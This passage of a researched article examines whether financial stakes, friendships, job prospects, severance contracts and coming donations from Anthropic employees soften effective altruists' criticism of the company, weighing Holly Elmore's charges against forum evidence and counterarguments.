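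Thomas said his own equity did not affect his decisions much. When he argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost it business, he couldn't recall ever thinking about his shares. Another commenter objected that people don't see everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is weak evidence that it isn't there. Thomas accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt him. He said he was surely biased in many ways, but that his friends, his surroundings and his secure, prestigious job influenced him far more than the shares did.

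Thomas's other argument is a bigger problem for the donation defence. He pointed out that his colleagues will give far more than he will to much the same causes, so even with no shares he would have had 99% as strong an altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If he is right, giving the shares away does not remove the conflict of interest. The employee no longer gains personally from a higher share price, but the causes they care about still do, and a devoted altruist may want that even more than personal gain.

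Scholl was mainly worried about people whose judgement affects safety decisions. Elmore calls being "invested in the bad future" morally corrupting, an objection that applies to every shareholder, including those with no say over safety.

### Where the money is likely to go

If employees gave their money to groups campaigning for a pause, they would at least be paying people to oppose the company that made them rich. In an early 2026 forecast, Transformer called this unlikely to happen on any significant scale. It predicted that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that also wants a halt, would probably receive little, while alignment research, safety testing and moderate policy groups could receive a lot. The article does not trace individual gifts to pause groups. Donors can also give anonymously through donor-advised funds, so some may have supported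 a pause without anyone knowing.

Much of the rest may go to causes unrelated to AI. Donors who follow GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their results, would mostly pay for malaria medicine, bed nets, vaccines and vitamins. AsiaOne reported that Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of effective altruism, called the coming donations a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. Such gifts could save many lives, but they would not reduce the danger from AI.

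Some of the money has gone into politics. By early 2026 Anthropic's employees had given about $400,000 to four candidates, among them Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who are known for supporting AI safety laws. The company gave $40 million that year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. These donations support regulation, which can fall well short of a pause. The match covers only gifts to charities, so it draws employees' money away from politics. Thomas now thinks he may have been wrong to pledge half his shares, since political giving might have done more good even without the match.

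## Do ties to Anthropic soften criticism from effective altruists?

Many effective altruists who own no Anthropic shares have other reasons not to offend the company. They may have friends there, want a job there, or run a charity that hopes for donations from its employees. In early 2025 Elmore wrote that so many effective altruists worked at Anthropic that it was "shielded from scrutiny within EA". Her claim covers several kinds of influence, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

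### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei is one of several personal links between Anthropic and effective altruism. Her brother Dario once shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, when Dario and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the work on Claude's character, used to be married to MacAskill. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of the company's directors. In 2025 the trust's members included Zach Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum.

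Anthropic's leaders have played down the company's ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term was outdated. Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization". A forum post that called these answers dishonest scored 283, which is very high for the site. An Anthropic employee posting as RavenclawPrefect, who identifies as an EA and knows many colleagues who do, agreed that the company should be less evasive. The employee found the quotes misleading on their own but thought some commenters were too harsh about remarks that a journalist had selected. The employee also noted that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people associated with EA.

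These links show that friendship could affect what people say, but the only evidence that it does is testimony. When Elmore complained about the movement's lack of courage, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that he had struggled with this himself, especially while he worked there. He wrote that peer pressure, money and status have strong effects, "including on people who think they are unaffected". Elmore says that EA was like an extended family to her, and that it made her choose between the community and doing the right thing.

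Another forum user objected that friends can also influence a lab employee. They can keep the employee honest, the user argued, and could even agree in advance to step in if they see signs of change. Elmore replied that this badly underestimated the pressure, because a small group of nonprofits and individuals faced some of the most valuable companies in the world. She said the companies would not absorb a few researchers' values "by osmosis".

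### Hoping for a job

Elmore calls EA's safety wing "a talent program for Anthropic" because, as she told Shapira, technical safety people go "almost entirely into industry". Much technical safety research requires access to the labs' models, so people who learn to do it tend to end up at the labs. Ambitious newcomers then come to admire those jobs.

A forum user with experience of both worlds disagreed, saying that EAs usually made up less than 25% of a frontier lab's trust and safety team but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects. These are one person's impressions, and Elmore could accept them, because a movement can staff most of the unglamorous projects and still send its most sought-after people to labs.

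80,000 Hours adds to these ties by recommending some lab jobs. A commenter complained in late 2025 that its job board still listed dozens of safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. Elmore exaggerates when she says that labs were the only good destination it would recommend, since it also promotes careers in AI policy and in research outside the companies. But encouraging people to apply to Anthropic gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

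It is harder to establish whether these ties keep effective altruists quiet. The student who asked why they were so friendly with Anthropic suspected that many of them hoped to work there and would not denounce a future employer. The student pointed out that more than 700 people had attended a recent EA conference, while AI protests in San Francisco drew fewer than 50. Nick Laing, a forum regular who works on global health in Uganda, offered a less sinister explanation: effective altruists tend to prefer quiet research and policy work to protest. He also suspected that the movement was reluctant to turn against the labs after spending years encouraging people to join their safety teams.

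Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute gives a more direct example in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. He reports that someone at a leading AI company would have signed a 2025 statement against racing to superintelligence, but feared the professional consequences. This is one anecdote about someone already at a company, whereas Elmore's claim is mainly about people outside.

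### Contracts and permission to speak

Elmore also told Shapira that Anthropic makes people sign all the kinds of contracts that caused an outcry at OpenAI, meaning non-disclosure agreements and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising the company. This was partly true until 2024. That year Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reported that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise.

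McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that non-disparagement terms had been standard in the company's severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. The company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed such terms could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

McCandlish understated how secret some of the agreements were. He regretted that some had been "unclear" about secrecy, but a researcher who left in mid-2022 replied that theirs had explicitly banned any mention of the agreement. Anthropic later released that person from the whole agreement. McCandlish's general promise covered only safety, and he did not say whether other former employees could criticise the company on other subjects.

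Even so, the comparison with OpenAI is unfair. Departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. McCandlish said Anthropic had never put earned shares at risk, so people who refused to sign there gave up only their severance, which a startup founder in the discussion put at a few weeks' or months' pay. Elmore spoke as if Anthropic still used these agreements, but offered no evidence that it had resumed the practice. The agreements also bind only people who have worked at the company, so they cannot explain why anyone else would hold back criticism.

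Carlsmith negotiated his own terms for public writing before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. Otherwise he can write freely, including about AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. He still expects some friction from confidential information, informal social pressure and being busy. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

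These terms are generous, and in his announcement he used some of the freedom they allow. He wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and might have pushed harder for regulation. But he had shown the post to the company's communications staff before publishing it, and a less famous recruit might not get the same terms.

### Open Philanthropy's refusal

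The most serious charge is that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, turned down work on a pause in order to serve Anthropic. Elmore knew how the funder operated from her time at Rethink Priorities. She raised a pause as a possible new area for it, as she had done with other causes for other people. She told Shapira that Open Philanthropy would pay for brief studies of all sorts of bizarre causes, so she could not see why it would skip this one. She later heard that its staff privately called Anthropic "our player".

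The phrase is hearsay. Elmore doesn't say who told her or what reasons the staff gave her, so nobody else can judge whether those reasons were nonsensical. One of her readers pointed out that a refusal could reflect strong opposition, a proposal that narrowly missed the funder's standard, or anything in between.

A grantmaker could also have had respectable reasons, unrelated to who owned Anthropic, for not funding a pause in 2023. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, argued around then that a pause would achieve much more later, when the systems were more dangerous. He argued that an early voluntary pause might use up the chance for a later one, and that asking for it would take a lot of political capital for a small benefit. He said he might feel differently about a binding agreement among the great powers. When a forum user cited him against her, Elmore replied that Shulman had told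 her he objected only to unilateral pauses, which her group does not advocate. The user then quoted him at length to show that he also thought it was too early.

Open Philanthropy's staff also wrote publicly about the danger while Carlsmith worked there, publishing reports on how AI might seize power or help a small group stage a coup.

The financial link is real, but Elmore overstates its size. She recalled that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave "either five hundred or seven hundred million dollars" to start Anthropic. The company's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million in total. Jaan Tallinn, another large EA donor, led the round, and Moskovitz was one of several other investors. He therefore had money in Anthropic when his foundation's staff met Elmore. That is a conflict of interest whatever the amount,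 but it doesn't show that he or the staff acted on it.

Tallinn's example suggests that a stake in Anthropic doesn't always keep investors from funding its critics. He is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Elmore names among the funders of PauseAI US.

### Waiting for Anthropic's money

Charities have a new reason to soften their criticism of Anthropic as its employees begin to give their wealth away. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) compares the mood among effective altruists with the months before FTX collapsed, when he wrote a post about his worries but never published it. He hears about the coming money every day. People have offered him jobs that pay far more than he needs and have no clear benefit to the world, and have told him that moving to San Francisco would make him ten to a thousand times more influential. He turned all this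 down to start a small charity, and felt that the community treated his choice as a mistake.

Rowe complains that people he knows now spend more time trying to influence Anthropic's employees than working out how to do good. This shift in attention could weaken criticism of the company without anyone deciding to hold back. Rowe doesn't say that anyone has kept quiet about Anthropic or accuse it of fraud, and he describes many of its staff as thoughtful and generous.

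Some testimony suggests that money affects candour. James Özden, who works at a grantmaking foundation, has noticed that people listen to him more attentively, agree with him more and laugh more at his jokes than they used to. The same will probably happen to an Anthropic engineer with millions to give. Rowe has also warned that sending the donations through a few like-minded funds would give a few dozen people power over the movement. Each charity would then depend on fewer people and have more reason to please each of them.

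Before most of the money existed, one commenter estimated that EA-aligned people's shares in Anthropic might be worth $5 billion to $30 billion, and suggested worrying less about how the company talked about EA and more about how it used its money and power. The forum user Jason replied that a movement expecting such sums had a conflict of interest. He said its members might go easy on Anthropic or be especially hard on OpenAI, and charities might hesitate to criticise even if their donors would not have minded. Outsiders would also have reason to discount what the movement said about AI companies, even when it was right.

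### Critical posts, votes and a small poll

EA Forum users often reward attacks on Anthropic, which they probably wouldn't do if fear of the company governed the forum. Rowe's post scored 414, and two comments in which Elmore complained that the movement was too close to the AI industry scored 51 and 39. Her "selling out" post ended near zero, but it received about 60 votes, so many readers must have voted for it. Jason thought that harsh posts usually lose votes for their tone, whatever they argue. Elmore says that in the same week the forum featured one of her posts, the moderators reprimanded her for being upset that many users were part of the problem.

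PauseAI US also did very well in the forum's 2024 donation election, in which users vote on how to divide a fund. It narrowly missed a payout, but some readers of the discussion then donated to it separately.

Defenders of the movement often cite a poll in which 26% of responding forum users wanted to pause AI now and only 5% wanted to accelerate it in a safe American lab. Denkenberger (2025) ran the poll for *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* in August 2025 and got 39 votes, so these shares represent about ten people and two people, respectively. Another 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred. Denkenberger warned that the sample was tiny and could be badly biased.

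His second question, which drew 27 votes, is more relevant to lab jobs. Around 70% thought it acceptable to work at an AI lab in some capacity, and about half of those accepted capabilities work. Together the two results look much like the pattern Elmore complains about, in which people want AI slowed or stopped but don't object to colleagues who help build it. When someone quoted the 5% figure against her farewell post, another user replied that it missed the point, because her target was people who believe the labs may kill everyone and remain friendly with them anyway.

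Elmore thinks the forum is the wrong place to look for the problem, which she sees in the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members work on AI directly. She thinks the forum's younger and less involved users like the idea of a pause about as much as the general public does. In the forum discussion of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a critic of Anthropic made the same objection to Denkenberger's poll, which included nobody from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism or 80,000 Hours, no large donors, and only one of the 25 highest-scoring users.

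This is a fair objection to the poll, but it also makes Elmore's claim hard to disprove, because she can set aside any criticism of Anthropic from outside the core. She has dismissed well-known critics just as readily. When a user mentioned a critical post by someone called Zach, she said that anyone who counted a post with "maybe" in its title as scrutiny was showing her the problem.

### Telling silence from disagreement

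Someone who goes easy on Anthropic may be afraid, or may think the company does more good than harm, and asking them does little to settle which. In the discussion of Rowe's post, Ben West, another forum regular, said he knew of few convincing cases of AI companies corrupting people, and that most of those he had met had never shared the usual fears about AI. calebp replied that intelligent people who had been corrupted would also have thoughtful reasons, so West's standard of proof might miss most real cases.

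One better test than guessing at people's motives is to compare those who have ties with those who don't. One forum user who had never taken money from Coefficient Giving and had no particular plans to work at a lab still found Elmore's arguments unconvincing. If people like this reject a pause about as often as people with friends and funders at stake, the ties explain little of the opposition.

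Another test is whether people change their minds when their circumstances change. Carlsmith published many of his core views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so readers can check whether he becomes more favourable to the company and, if so, whether he gives new arguments. This test would still miss the effect of hiring, since Anthropic is likely to hire people who already think well of it.

Private opinions would be the most useful evidence. Tegmark invited lab employees to tell him they would sign his statement if a certain number of colleagues also did. A long list of such offers would show that many people were holding back, and an anonymous survey of safety researchers could show the same for those outside the labs.

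In early 2026, a forum user worried about Anthropic's donations proposed watching charities' budgets. The user predicted that within five years, money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups calling for binding limits on AI would grow more slowly than the rest. Slower growth would leave the movement less able to oppose Anthropic, whatever the motives behind it. It would not prove that fear was the cause, since donors may honestly think those groups are ineffective.

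### Shame and the threat of trials

Elmore's remedy is for people who take lab jobs to lose friends and standing. She has said she won't attend any party where she has to be nice to lab staff and let them feel included in safety work. She thinks Carlsmith took a lab job partly because he knew he wouldn't be punished for it, and she was appalled to see people congratulate him.

She has also warned lab staff of legal punishment. In a blog post, she imagined the danger becoming obvious, governments imposing a pause, and the public then wanting justice. Her model is the Nuremberg trials, where the Allies convicted Nazi leaders of crimes that no law had defined when they committed them. She told Shapira that prison would be just for people who knowingly expose others to a risk they openly admit. She rejects vigilante justice and does not advocate executions, and she thinks a court might spare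 people who helped fix the problem. She wants the warning to make lab staff imagine how others will judge them and leave while they can.

Shapira rejected this. He thought lawmakers should first ban the work and then punish people who broke the ban. The threat of prosecution could also backfire, because lab employees who expect to be put on trial if there is a pause have a strong reason to prevent one.

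Shame might work better, since people care what their friends think. But one LessWrong commenter who considers Anthropic harmful pointed out that its employees' friends mostly approve of their work. Elmore's disapproval is more likely to hurt people who already partly agree with her. It also ends friendships in which a worried employee might confide in an outsider, although she says that anyone with "dirt" to share can still contact her.

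Several people on the forum felt that Elmore had targeted them unfairly. After her fundraising appeal, a user called Tristan told her that her angry posts were driving away potential supporters, and she accused him of threatening not to care about the problem. Someone who had worked with Tristan then explained that he had helped one of her staff on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress. Another user said they were undecided about a pause and did not consider themselves an EA, but kept finding themselves included in her "you". Elmore wrote that she wanted people to join because they believed in the work, "not bc I was nice to them".

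One reader defended Elmore's anger as a way to recruit people who care about AI risk but are tired of EA's manners and its deference to certain organisations. The reader thought it showed them they could organise elsewhere, though nobody has counted how many joined because of it. When Elmore wrote off the movement in her farewell post, a reader who had given PauseAI $30,000 asked her not to, and named two of her posts that had helped persuade them. One made the case for taking AI safety to the public, and the other argued that a pause was the only safe approach to digital minds.
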